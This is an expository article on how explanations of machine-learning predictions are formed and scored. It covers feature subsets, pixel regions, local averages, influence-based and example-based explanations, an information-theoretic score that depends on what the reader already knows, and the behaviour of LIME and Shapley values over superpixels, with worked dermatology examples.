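# Local averages, neighbouring pixels and training examples as explanations of machine-learning predictions

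## What an explanation of a prediction can consist of

Machine-learning models compute predictions from numbers. A model that classifies photographs takes in the brightness of every pixel, a speech recogniser takes in a sequence of audio samples, and a model that estimates whether a patient will return to hospital takes in a table row containing the patient's age, length of stay and test results. Each number is called a *feature*, and all the features of one photograph, recording or patient make up a data point.

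To build a model, developers collect data points with known right answers, called labels. They run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs come close to those labels. The *loss* measures how far a prediction is from its label. *Retraining* means running the procedure again, usually after changing the training data.

A trained model is a function h that returns a prediction h(x) for a new data point x. The person using that prediction may ask why the model made it. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (Jung and Nardelli, 2020) mentions a dermatologist, a city planner and a subscriber to a streaming service as examples of such users. Giving them h itself is rarely enough. A deep neural network is a composition of a very large number of non-linear functions, and even a weighted sum of a few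 features, which an engineer can read easily, can be opaque to someone with no training in linear algebra. An explanation therefore has to be something smaller than h, which the person receives together with h(x).

Jung and Nardelli list three things an explanation could consist of: a few of the input's features, simple local statistics of features that belong together (nearby pixels in an image, consecutive samples of an audio signal), or carefully chosen data points. It helps to separate a group of features from a number computed from that group, which makes four forms.

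### Features, regions, averages and examples

A *feature subset* is an explanation that names a few of the input's features as the ones that mattered. It works well for tables. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) used a classic table of 150 iris flowers that lists the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals. Its classifier separated *Iris versicolor* from two other species, and the two petal measurements mattered most. A feature subset for one of these flowers is therefore "petal length, petal width", and anyone with the flower in hand can check both. The subset omits whether the petals were large or small. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, but both would get the same explanation.

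An *attribution score* is a number representing how much one unit of the input contributed to the prediction. Camburu's *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a model that rates the review "The movie was very good." four stars out of five. The feature subset is "very" and "good". Attribution scores also show how much each word contributed: 3 for "good" and 1 for "very". These scores add up to the prediction, but not all scoring methods have this property.

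Subsets of features are harder to use as explanations when the input is an image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, has 150,528 features, and a subset of five might begin with the red value in row 80, column 112. This means very little to a reader, since the same value could come from a brick, a shirt or a sunset. The choice of pixel is also close to arbitrary. *Reduction of Blocking Artifacts In JPEG Compressed Image* (2012) explains, in the context of compression, that a pixel's neighbours predict its value reasonably well, so the pixel alone carries little information. If four adjoining pixels have the brightness values 118, 120, 121 and 121, hiding the second removes almost nothing from the picture, and a subset that included the third instead would work as well.

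Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) found in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on an image classifier's output, which surprised them because they had expected none. But they could make little sense of which single pixels counted for the predicted class and which against it. Removing windows of ten by ten pixels gave a picture that people could read, and very large windows gave a blur.

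Such a window is a *region*, a group of neighbouring pixels treated as one unit. Regions suit photographs because, as *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) notes, neighbouring patches often belong to the same object, boundary or texture. A region can be a square or a *superpixel*, which an algorithm finds by grouping pixels of similar colour and position. An explanation can then consist of regions such as "the beak" and "the eye", with a score for each.

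A *local average* is the mean value of features that lie next to each other in space or time. For the four pixels above, it is 120. Adding the average to a region turns the explanation "this patch" into "this patch is dark". Averaging loses detail, since fine black and white stripes can have the same mean as plain grey. The person may also have worked out the average already. Jung and Nardelli's experiment on an aerial photograph of Helsinki predicts the grey value of one pixel from the pixels in two adjacent rectangles. They use the average over the rectangles to represent the user's own summary of the data, and value an explanation by the information it adds to that summary.

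The remaining form, the *example-based explanation*, shows whole data points instead of features, such as earlier photographs, earlier patients or other films. It requires very little of the person who receives it. But a photograph could be included for quite different reasons, depending on what the person was asking.

### Three questions behind one "why"

Someone who asks why a model made a prediction may want to know which part of the input the output depends on, which training points led the model to give this output, or which known cases resemble the new one. Feature subsets, regions and local averages address the first question. Examples can address either of the other two, and readers can't tell which from the examples alone, so whoever presents them should state how they were chosen.

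An explanation can describe how a fixed model's prediction depends on the input. The most direct test is to hide part of the input, run h again and compare the outputs. Most models cannot accept a gap, so the hidden part must be filled with a *replacement value*. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a pioneering method of this kind covered parts of the image with grey squares. Zintgraf and colleagues instead used pixels from the same place in other images, or values sampled to fit the surrounding pixels. These choices give different scores, because a grey square adds a new object to the picture.

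Attribution scores can also come from a gradient or a surrogate model. The *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount, and for many models one calculation gives it for all features. Its sign shows whether larger petals would raise or lower the probability of a species, which the iris subset did not show. A *surrogate model* is a simple model fitted to imitate the real one around a single input. LIME, a widely used method, runs the real model on many versions of the input with parts switched on or off, fits a weighted sum to the outputs, and uses the weights as attribution scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that the methods can disagree about the same prediction. The methods imitate the model over different neighbourhoods of the input, and changing a feature slightly is a different test from deleting it.

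The explanations so far take the model as given. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction depends on the training data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) phrases their question as a counterfactual, asking what would happen to the prediction if one sample had been absent from the training set. The direct test is to delete the sample, retrain the model, and compare the two predictions. The difference, in the prediction or in its loss, is the sample's *influence*. Retraining once per sample is impractical with millions of training points, so practical methods estimate the influence.

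An experiment by Koh and Liang shows how much influence scores can add to an explanation. They trained a model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Before training, they removed 20 children who had not returned, leaving only four children in the training data, three of whom had returned. The model then misjudged many children in the test data. Inspecting its weights did not expose the cause, because 14 features had a larger weight than the one that marks a patient as a child. For one misjudged child, however, the four children in the training data had the highest influence scores, each 30 to 40 times that of the next patient. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of influence scores, because the weights describe the model as a whole rather than its prediction for one patient. Hiding the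 "child" feature for that patient might well have revealed the problem too, but it would not have shown that the model's behaviour towards children depended on four records.

A prediction can be explained by showing examples that resemble the input. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) classes methods that do this as a separate family, case-based methods, which present similar samples as evidence for a prediction. Some of them compare the input with prototypes, which are examples typical of a class. *Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training for glioma classification* (2021) describes a tool of this kind for brain tumours, which shows experts the atlas images closest to the new scan, judged by the activity of the neurons in the network's hidden layers. In general, a reference image can be a good comparison even if the model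 never trained on it, in which case its influence is zero.

The training images that most influence a prediction often resemble the image being classified. For a photograph of a samosa, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) found that the training images with the strongest positive influence were of other triangular, golden-brown samosas. How closely they resemble it depends on the model. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish and examined one fish image that both classified correctly. In the support vector machine, which compares images by pixel distance, training images far from the test image had almost no influence. In the classifier built on the deep network Inception, influence was much less closely related to pixel distance, and some of the images that helped most in classifying the fish were of dogs.

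### One skin photograph, three answers

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole with a ruler along one edge of the frame, and a network gives a probability of 0.80 that the mole is malignant. The numbers in this example are invented, but the procedures are the ones just described.

| Question | Procedure | Answer for this photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the input does the output depend on? | Hide one region at a time behind nearby skin colour and run the same model | Mole hidden: 0.35, so its score is 0.45. Ruler hidden: 0.55, score 0.25. Bare skin hidden: 0.79, score 0.01 |
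| Which training points shaped the model? | Leave out one training photograph, retrain, and run the new model on this photograph | Without one malignant mole beside a ruler: 0.78. Without one benign mole beside a ruler: 0.83 |
| Which known cases resemble this one? | Search a labelled archive for the closest activity in the network's hidden layers | Two malignant moles and one benign, all three beside a ruler |

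The ruler example is realistic. Clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, as *CAMEO* (2026) explains, so rulers are correlated with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports that, in a "very rough cursory count" of a public collection of skin images, some kind of measuring device appeared in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. The networks in that work learned to use even this modest difference. The archive search is realistic as well. When *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) ranked skin images by their distance in a network's features, the images closest to a query could share hair or coloured patches with it, a kind of similarity that a dermatologist would not have chosen.

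Each row of the table supports a different action. The ruler's score is a reason to crop the photograph and run the model again. The influence figures are evidence that the training set needs more photographs of benign moles with rulers, and the archive cases let the dermatologist compare the moles by eye. The rows cannot replace one another, because the dermatologist cannot tell from the ruler's score how the model came to depend on the ruler, or from a training photograph's influence what in that photograph was responsible.

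Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, observe that researchers rarely connect the two views, and propose a method that divides a training image's estimated influence among its regions. They applied it to models that take both images and text as input. For one chest X-ray with a prediction of oedema (fluid in the lungs), the most influential training example was paired with a question about a different finding, consolidation, but its report described congestion of the lung's blood vessels, which is closely related to oedema. A search for training images with the same label would have missed this example. It is one of a handful of illustrations, and it relies on estimated influence.

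Any of these explanations can be judged by its *faithfulness*, which is how well it matches what the model actually does. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with medical plausibility. An explanation that attributes a quarter of the probability to a ruler looks absurd to a dermatologist but may be entirely faithful. One way to test faithfulness is to change the image and see how the prediction changes. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a skin-cancer classifier on data where coloured patches appeared only in benign images. When they inserted such patches into images of malignant lesions, misdiagnoses rose significantly. For one of those misdiagnosed images, an explanation that included the lesion but not the patch would be unfaithful, even if it looked sensible.

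## Choosing a form by what it tells the person who receives it

Several explanations of one prediction can all be faithful and still differ in how much they tell the reader. A dermatologist who has looked at a mole already knows that it is dark, so an explanation that points this out adds little. Jung and Nardelli's formula scores an explanation by how much less surprising it makes the prediction to a particular person, given what that person has already learned from the input.

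### Scoring an explanation by the surprise it removes

The formula uses three quantities, each computed from the features x of a data point. The first is the prediction, ŷ = h(x). The second is a number u, the person's own summary of the data point. It could be the output of a much simpler model that uses only the few features the person considers relevant, or a property such as the distance between the eyes in a photograph of a face. The third is the explanation e, which is whatever the person receives besides ŷ.

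Entropy measures uncertainty. H(ŷ | u) is the uncertainty about the prediction that remains for someone who has u, and H(ŷ | u, e) is what remains once that person also has e. The difference is the *conditional mutual information*:

I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Learning the answer to a yes/no question with even odds gives 0.69 nats.

These entropies are averages over many data points, so the score applies to a rule for producing explanations, such as "always report the brightness of this patch". A rule with a high score can still produce a useless explanation for one photograph. The formula also treats ŷ as unknown to the person, so it measures how well they could have anticipated the prediction from u and e, although in practice they receive the prediction and the explanation together.

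Jung and Nardelli look for the highest-scoring explanation in a restricted set, F. Limiting F to a few simple explanations makes them easy to understand and the set quick to search, but may leave out more informative ones. In the case they work out in full, F contains the explanations that report the values of at most s features. For an iris, such an explanation shows whether the petals were large or small, which the plain feature subset does not.

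### Four pixels and two readers

The score is easy to compute when all the quantities are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Entropy then depends only on variance:

I(e; ŷ | u) = ½ ln [ Var(ŷ | u) / Var(ŷ | u, e) ]

In this example, four neighbouring pixels lie on the same surface. The brightness of each pixel is the sum of a common part and its own noise, each with variance 1. The model's prediction, ŷ, is the average of the four brightnesses plus an independent term from elsewhere in the image, with variance 0.25. Averaging cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so the average has variance 1.25 and ŷ has variance 1.5.

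The first reader knows nothing about the image. One pixel has variance 2 and covariance 1.25 with ŷ, so knowing its value removes 1.25²/2 = 0.78 of the variance of ŷ and leaves 0.72, for a score of ½ ln(1.5/0.72) = 0.37 nats. The sum of two pixels has variance 6 and covariance 2.5 with ŷ, so knowing both pixels leaves 0.46 and scores 0.59 nats. The local average leaves only the variance of the independent term, 0.25, and scores ½ ln(1.5/0.25) = 0.90 nats. A list of all four pixel values would also score 0.90, so giving this reader one number instead of four loses no information about ŷ.

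For a reader who already knows the average, the remaining variance is 0.25, and all of it comes from elsewhere in the image. None of the four pixels can reduce it, so one pixel, two pixels and the average all score 0 for this reader.

This reader can still learn something from another part of the image. Suppose a feature there equals the independent term plus noise of variance 0.25. The feature halves the second reader's remaining variance, which gives it a score of 0.35 nats, but it is almost useless to the first reader.

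| Explanation | Reader who knows nothing about the image | Reader who knows the average |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four pixels | 0.37 | 0 |
| Two of the four pixels | 0.59 | 0 |
| The local average | 0.90 | 0 |
| The feature elsewhere in the image | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The best explanation for one reader is the worst for the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI-assisted decisions. The AI's advice can be useful to non-experts but almost useless to an expert who already has the information it provides, and improving the AI in the areas the expert already knows changes little.

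### Finding the features by regression

The Gaussian case leads to an algorithm. The variance that remains given u does not depend on the explanation, so the best subset is the one that leaves the least variance once the person has it. That remaining variance equals the smallest mean squared error with which a weighted sum of u and the chosen features can predict ŷ. The search for the most informative explanation has become a regression. It looks for the weights α and β that minimise the average of

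(ŷ − αu − β₁x₁ − … − βₙxₙ)²

with at most s of the weights β different from zero. The features with non-zero weights form the explanation.

To run the algorithm, someone collects a sample of data points, applies the model to each one, and asks the person for a summary of each. The algorithm doesn't need the true labels or access to the model's internals. Asking for the summaries takes the most effort. The result is one subset for this person, used for every data point.

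An exact search soon becomes impractical, since there are more than 75 million ways to choose five features out of 100. Jung and Nardelli therefore also give a version based on the Lasso, a standard regression method. It replaces the limit s with a penalty λ(|β₁| + … + |βₙ|) added to the total squared error, which makes many weights exactly zero. The penalty does not apply to α, the weight on the person's own summary, so the regression adds features only when they improve on that summary.

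The Lasso can stand in for the exact search when the features are only weakly correlated with each other and with u. It works poorly on neighbouring pixels. Any two of the four pixels above have a correlation of 0.5, and all four are interchangeable. For the reader who knows nothing, a Lasso computed from the exact variances must therefore give them equal weights, so it keeps all four or drops all four and never returns just one. With a finite sample, chance differences decide which pixels it keeps. A sensible fix is to give the regression whole-patch averages as candidates.

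In Jung and Nardelli's test case, the aerial photograph of Helsinki, the summary u is the local average, because someone with experience of image processing might already have it in mind. The average would therefore score 0 as an explanation, as in the right-hand column of the table. An explanation has to consist of individual pixels that add something to the average. The article prints no results and refers readers to a Python notebook, so the experiment shows how to set up the problem but gives no evidence that the chosen pixels are informative.

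### Leaving the person out, or writing down what everyone knows

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used the same idea without u. Its method, L2X, maximises the unconditional mutual information I(e; ŷ), which amounts to using the left-hand column of the table for everyone. L2X also chooses a new subset of units for each input. It trains a selector network, which takes the whole input and picks a fixed number of units, together with a predictor network, which learns to reproduce the model's output from those units alone. The better the predictor does, the more information the selected units must carry about that output.

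The units can be groups of features. For a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, Chen and colleagues divided each image into 49 patches of four by four pixels and used the selector to pick four patches. With the rest of the image set to zero, the classifier gave the same answer as it had for the full image in 95.8% of cases. In film reviews, ten selected words were enough to reproduce the model's prediction about 90% of the time, and one selected sentence was enough about 85% of the time.

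Leaving out u avoids the need to interview anyone, and it is reasonable when the readers are unknown. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still scores highlighted words this way, by the fraction of uncertainty about a model's behaviour that the top few words remove. However, an explanation can score highly even if it repeats what every reader already knows.

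*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course by showing every reader a context C and explaining only departures from it. The context consists of the recent level of each series, how much it varies, and its usual daily or weekly pattern. For electricity demand, the explanation would leave out the ordinary evening peak, which would take up some of its limited space, and include an unusually high Tuesday morning. On three benchmark datasets, the forecaster based its departures from the usual pattern on 14–20% of the recent history, and its mean squared error stayed within 3.5% of that of a version that used all of it.

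Zheng and colleagues' criterion differs from Jung and Nardelli's in two ways. The context C is the same for all readers, so someone who does not understand the printed pattern gets no help. And Zheng and colleagues maximise I(E; Y | C), which is information about the true future Y instead of the forecast ŷ. They ensure separately, through the network's design, that the forecast depends only on the context and the selected data.

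### Changing the model instead of the explanation

If a prediction surprises someone, the developer can also train a less surprising model. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up co-written by Jung, adds H(ŷ | u) to the training loss as a penalty. A weight λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for predictions the person could have guessed from u. In a linear model, the penalty is the squared gap between the prediction and the best multiple of u.

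They also built a version for decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes/no tests. The first test is on u, and each later test can add at most one bit of uncertainty, so limiting the depth of the tree limits the surprise. For tweets, u recorded whether a message contained any of the five words most frequent in inappropriate tweets. A tree limited to two further tests classified 92.9% of held-out tweets correctly. The article gives no figure for an unrestricted tree, so the restriction's effect on accuracy is unknown.

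Predictions that hardly vary are easy to guess, so a model can satisfy this penalty by making its predictions vary less. In the one-feature linear case that Zhang and colleagues solve by hand, the limit on surprise caps the slope. If the best slope is 1 and the cap is 0.5, the predictions spread half as widely as they should. The person is less surprised but doesn't understand any better why the predictions differ.

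### High scores for poor explanations

No explanation can score higher than the prediction itself, because someone who hears "the model predicts malignant because its output is malignant" has no uncertainty left about the output. For a continuous ŷ, the Gaussian formula gives an infinite score because the remaining variance is zero. The set F has to exclude such restatements. Allowing only a few input features usually excludes them, but a hospital table may contain a risk score from an earlier version of the same model, and the regression would select that column.

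Written explanations have the same problem. *REV* (2022) points out that a vacuous rationale can predict the label well, and proposes a conditional measure that counts only the new information in the rationale.

An explanation can also restate the prediction through its choice of features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it select one pixel per image. Its predictor then identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, although the brightness of one pixel is too little information for that. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jung and Nardelli's algorithm avoids this failure because it uses the same features for every data point, so the choice of features cannot encode individual answers.

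Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which tests the selected features with a separate network. That network is trained on inputs with features hidden at random, so it cannot learn the code. EVAL-X catches crude codes but not all codes. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations from the predicted label and the words most associated with it, using nothing else from the model. With ten words per film review, these explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, above the threshold meant to expose them.

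The true label can also leak into an explanation. According to *Don't be fooled* (2023), an explanation method with access to the true label can select features that predict that label better than the complete input does. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines a selector as free of label leakage if, once the values of the selected features are known, learning which features were selected does not change the probability of any label.

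Even an honest feature can score well without affecting the prediction. Suppose the example had a fifth pixel, with the same common part and its own noise, and the model gave it a weight of zero. Its covariance with ŷ would be 1, so knowing its value would lower the variance of ŷ from 1.5 to 1.0. That would give it a score of 0.20 nats, more than half the score of a pixel that the model uses. Faithfulness therefore needs a separate test, because the score measures only what a reader can infer about the prediction.

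The same gap matters more for training examples. Suppose a skin classifier calls half of all moles malignant, and a search shows the reader one archive photograph whose diagnosis matches the prediction 90% of the time, for either answer. That diagnosis carries 0.37 nats about the prediction, whether or not the model trained on the photograph. Now suppose that one mislabelled training photograph has the largest influence on every prediction. A rule that shows the most influential training point would always show this photograph, and would score 0 because the reader cannot infer the prediction from a picture that never changes. Training on that photograph may still have shifted every output, so information about ŷ cannot replace a measurement of influence.

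A last difficulty is that people usually want to know ŷ only so that they can make a good decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it could improve a decision, such as whether to order a biopsy. They prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has the full input and the prediction, because it is computed from those two. Explanations are valuable because real people don't extract everything useful from the input by themselves. Jung and Nardelli's u describes this shortfall in a single number, and if u contained everything in x, all explanations would score 0.

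Guo and colleagues compared four forms of explanation on chest X-rays. Two were attribution scores, from LIME and from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. The other two were examples, the most similar case with the same predicted label and the most similar case with a different one. On their own, the examples carried more information about the disease than the attribution scores did. But all four forms added little to the information in the decisions clinicians would have made anyway, and the advantage of examples largely disappeared, for the same reason as in the four-pixel table. The clinicians were simulated from radiology reports, so this is weak evidence about real ones. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that people did better when SHAP scores came with a second explanation showing where the model had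 information they had not used.

### From the person's question to a form

The following steps lead from the question to a form. They use the score where it applies and add checks where it does not.

1. **Find out what the person is asking.** For a question about which training points shaped the prediction, measure influence and skip the remaining steps. For a question about similar cases, show labelled cases and state how they were chosen. The steps below are for someone asking which part of the input matters.
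2. **Record what the person already knows.** Before showing any explanation, ask for their guess at the prediction, or the number they would go by, on a sample of inputs. This is u. If the readers are unknown, print the obvious context for everyone and use that as u.
3. **List explanations the person could read.** For a table these are named columns, and for an image they are regions and the averages over them. Leave out anything computed from the prediction or the true label.
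4. **Compare the variance that remains.** Regress ŷ on u alone, then on u together with each candidate, and measure the errors on data points that the regression has not used. Prefer the simplest candidate that clearly reduces them. If the average of a region does as well as all its pixel values, report the average. If it does much worse, the pattern inside the region matters and the person should see the region itself.
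5. **If nothing reduces the errors, look at their size.** Small errors mean that the person can already anticipate the model. Large ones mean that the list lacks whatever drives the prediction, or that a weighted sum is too simple to capture it.
6. **Hide the chosen part and run the model again.** If the prediction stays the same, the part was only correlated with something the model uses.

For the photograph of the mole beside a ruler, a student who has no opinion about the case might learn most from the average darkness of the lesion. The dermatologist has already seen how dark it is. If u is her own assessment of the mole, the candidate most likely to reduce the remaining errors is the region containing the ruler, which she would have had no reason to consider.

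## Grouping neighbouring pixels into regions and scoring them

The scores for the mole and the ruler came from hiding one region at a time while everything else stayed visible. LIME hides many regions at once, in random combinations. This takes far more runs of the model, but it also captures how a region affects the prediction when other parts of the image are hidden.

### LIME for images, step by step

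Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the algorithm and its default settings. To explain the probability f that a model gives to one class:

1. Divide the image into d regions, which cover every pixel and do not overlap. The default algorithm, quickshift, produced about 60 regions per photograph in their tests.
2. Make n = 1,000 copies of the image. For each copy, toss a fair coin for every region. If zⱼ = 1, region j stays visible. If zⱼ = 0, a replacement value covers it, by default the region's own mean colour.
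3. Run the model on each copy and record its output, yᵢ.
4. Give each copy a weight πᵢ = exp(−D²/2ν²), with ν = 0.25. D is the cosine distance between the copy's list of zeros and ones and the all-ones list of the full image. It works out as 1 − √v, where v is the fraction of regions still visible.
5. Find the intercept β₀ and the weights β₁, …, β_d that minimise Σᵢ πᵢ(yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λΣⱼ βⱼ², with λ = 1. This weighted sum is the surrogate model.
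6. Read off βⱼ as the attribution score of region j, and highlight the regions with the highest positive scores, usually five.

A copy with half its regions visible has a weight of 0.50, and one with a tenth visible has a weight of 0.02. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes LIME with a Euclidean distance instead, and its formula gives a half-visible copy of an image with 20 regions a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The penalty λ then outweighs the data and pushes all the scores towards zero, so it is worth checking which distance the LIME software computes.

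The mole photograph illustrates the regression. Suppose the model gives the following probabilities of malignancy when the bare skin is visible, and 0.01 less in each case when the skin is hidden. These numbers are also invented.

| Visible | Probability |
|---|---|
| Mole and ruler | 0.80 |
| Mole only | 0.55 |
| Ruler only | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

If every copy has the same weight and there is no penalty, a region's score is the average output over the copies that show it minus the average over the copies that hide it. The outputs average 0.67 with the mole and 0.27 without it, so the mole scores 0.40. The ruler scores 0.57 − 0.37 = 0.20, and the skin 0.01. Hiding one region at a time gave the mole 0.45 and the ruler 0.25. LIME's scores are lower because the ruler adds 0.25 when the mole is visible but only 0.15 when it isn't, and LIME averages the two cases. By default, LIME gives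 more weight to nearly complete images, which would move the scores back towards 0.45 and 0.25.

Running the model a thousand times per explanation can take too much computation. If the model has useful gradients, a faster approximation averages each pixel's gradient along a straight path from the replacement image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the pixel's change. The resulting pixel scores, called integrated gradients, are added up within each region. Garreau and Mardaoui computed them from 20 points on the path for 1,000 photographs and three large networks. Typically, two or three of the top five regions were also in LIME's top five, far more than expected by chance. For a small network with one hidden layer, the two lists were almost identical.

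### Shapley values over the same regions

The main alternative to LIME's scores is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory. Imagine that all k regions start out hidden and appear one by one in random order. The Shapley value of a region is the average change in the output at the moment it appears. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, write it as a sum over all sets S of other regions:

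φⱼ = Σ_S [f(S and j visible) − f(S visible)] / [k · C(k−1, |S|)]

Here C(k−1, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| regions from the other k−1. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the outputs for the full image and the fully hidden one, but LIME's scores may not.

Garreau and Mardaoui illustrate the difference with a shape detector, a model that outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within a single region, LIME gives that region a score of 1 and all others 0. If it spans p regions, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1), because that is the chance that a copy showing one of the regions also shows the other p−1. Experiments on a handwritten digit, with black as the replacement value, matched this prediction. The scores fall this way even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into the next region.

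The Shapley value of each region is 1/p because the output changes only when the last piece of the shape appears, and each piece is equally likely to be last.

| Regions the shape spans | LIME score of each | LIME total | Shapley value of each | Score of each when hidden alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |

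All three methods rank the relevant regions above the rest. But with ten regions, LIME's scores are so small that the noise from random sampling can obscure them.

An exact Shapley calculation needs the output for every combination of regions, over a million runs for just 20 regions. Kernel SHAP estimates the values with LIME's regression, without the penalty and with a different weight for each copy:

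(k − 1) / [C(k, s) · s · (k − s)]

Here s is the number of visible regions. The weight is largest for copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty, which LIME's coin tosses rarely produce. Rashid and colleagues show that a copy's Shapley weight is inversely proportional to how often the coin tosses produce that number of visible regions, so most of the copies LIME draws are among those with the lowest weights.

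### Regions that are too large, and too many of them

A region's score is a total, so it doesn't show what each pixel contributed. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that when the model is a weighted sum of pixel values and the replacement value is black, LIME's score for a region is the sum of each pixel's weight times its value. Suppose a large region contains part of a ruler that adds 0.20 to the output, and skin texture that subtracts 0.15. The region scores 0.05, and the reader concludes that it hardly matters. Even if nothing cancels, the explanation colours the whole region, so it doesn't distinguish a ruler that fills a twentieth of the region from the skin around it.

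Smaller regions can isolate the ruler, but they may also cut a cue into pieces, with the result shown in the table. Using many small regions can also leave LIME's regression with almost no variation to fit. With 100 regions, about 96% of the copies that LIME generates have between 40 and 60 regions visible, scattered at random over the image. A classifier that cannot recognise an object in such a patchwork gives nearly the same low output for every copy.

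Rashid and colleagues tested the effect of the number of regions on a photograph that a network classified as a hyena with 99.46% probability. They divided it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 regions and averaged ten runs of 1,000 copies for each. With 50 regions, part of the image stood out in the scores. As the number of regions rose, the outputs became flatter and the scores became smaller and more uniform. They found the same pattern in some of the 150 photographs in their larger test.

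They fix this by choosing, for each copy, a new probability between 0 and 1 that a region stays visible, so the copies range from nearly empty to nearly complete. An extra weight in the regression then corrects for the oversampling of rare cases. The outputs covered a much wider range, and the scores differed more from one region to another. Noisy scores also differ a lot from one another, so the second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The hyena example is more persuasive, because the highlighted spot stayed in roughly the same place as the number of regions changed.

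More regions also mean more scores to estimate from the same data. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's scores stabilise with enough copies, but the number that guarantees this grows with the seventh power of d, so doubling the regions multiplies it by 128. At the default ν it also contains a factor of e⁶⁴, which makes it too large to use for planning a real experiment. Tan and colleagues measured the instability on 100 photographs, with ten random seeds each. At the default width of 0.25, even with more than 2,000 copies, two runs on the same image agreed on only about 11 of their 20 highest-scoring regions.

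### Ways to draw the regions

Quickshift and SLIC, the two standard algorithms for superpixels, both describe a pixel by its colour and position. Quickshift looks for dense clusters of such pixels. Its settings determine the number of regions, so Rashid and colleagues had to search for a distance setting for every photograph to get the number they wanted. SLIC starts from a chosen number of centres, assigns each pixel to the closest one, recalculates the centres and repeats. It gives more control over the number of regions and produces compact ones.

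Superpixels suit photographs in which colour changes at the edge of an object. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), in *LIMEcraft*, list cases where superpixels work badly, such as noisy images, partly covered objects, a zebra's stripes, and X-rays in which neighbouring organs have similar brightness. Their tool lets the user outline an object or load a ready-made mask, then subdivides the inside and the outside separately so that no region crosses the outline. In one test, the researchers removed the hair from an image of a skin lesion. The predicted probability of a harmless mole fell from 55% to 34%, and melanoma became the most likely class. Drawing regions by hand is a good way to test a suspicion, such as that hair affects the prediction, but it takes time for every image and helps less with cues that nobody has thought of.

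A regular grid ignores the content of the image, so it cuts through objects, but it gives every image the same number of regions in the same places. This makes it a useful baseline and allows comparisons between images with a fixed layout. For scanned pages, optical character recognition can draw a box around each piece of text, so that an invoice number or a heading becomes its own region.

Segmentation models, which are networks trained to outline objects, can also supply the regions. They can keep a whole animal in one region even if its coat has several colours, but they may not outline a faint texture or a mark in the background that the classifier relies on. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that combines these models with LIME but does not include them in its own comparison.

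Pixels can also be grouped into regions after they are scored. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, take pixel scores from an existing method and keep a superpixel if enough of its pixels score above a threshold. They set the threshold on held-out images, with the aim that the kept part of an image gets the same predicted class as the full image with a chosen probability. LIME customarily shows five regions, whereas this method selects them by a rule that someone can check. Selecting single pixels can leave scattered fragments, and the superpixel versions worked better across six image datasets.

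### Four checks on region scores

The most basic check is to repeat the explanation with new random copies. *Rank consistency* is the average Spearman correlation between the scores from each pair of runs, and equals 1 if every run puts the regions in the same order. It misses errors that every run shares, and a method can be consistent because it has measured nothing. One version of GLIME builds the weights into the sampling, so that each region stays visible with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the width. At the default width of 0.25, a given region is hidden about once in nine million draws. Tan and colleagues report stable scores at that width from only 200 to 400 copies. If their experiment followed the published formula, nearly all of those copies were the untouched image, which guaranteed stable scores.

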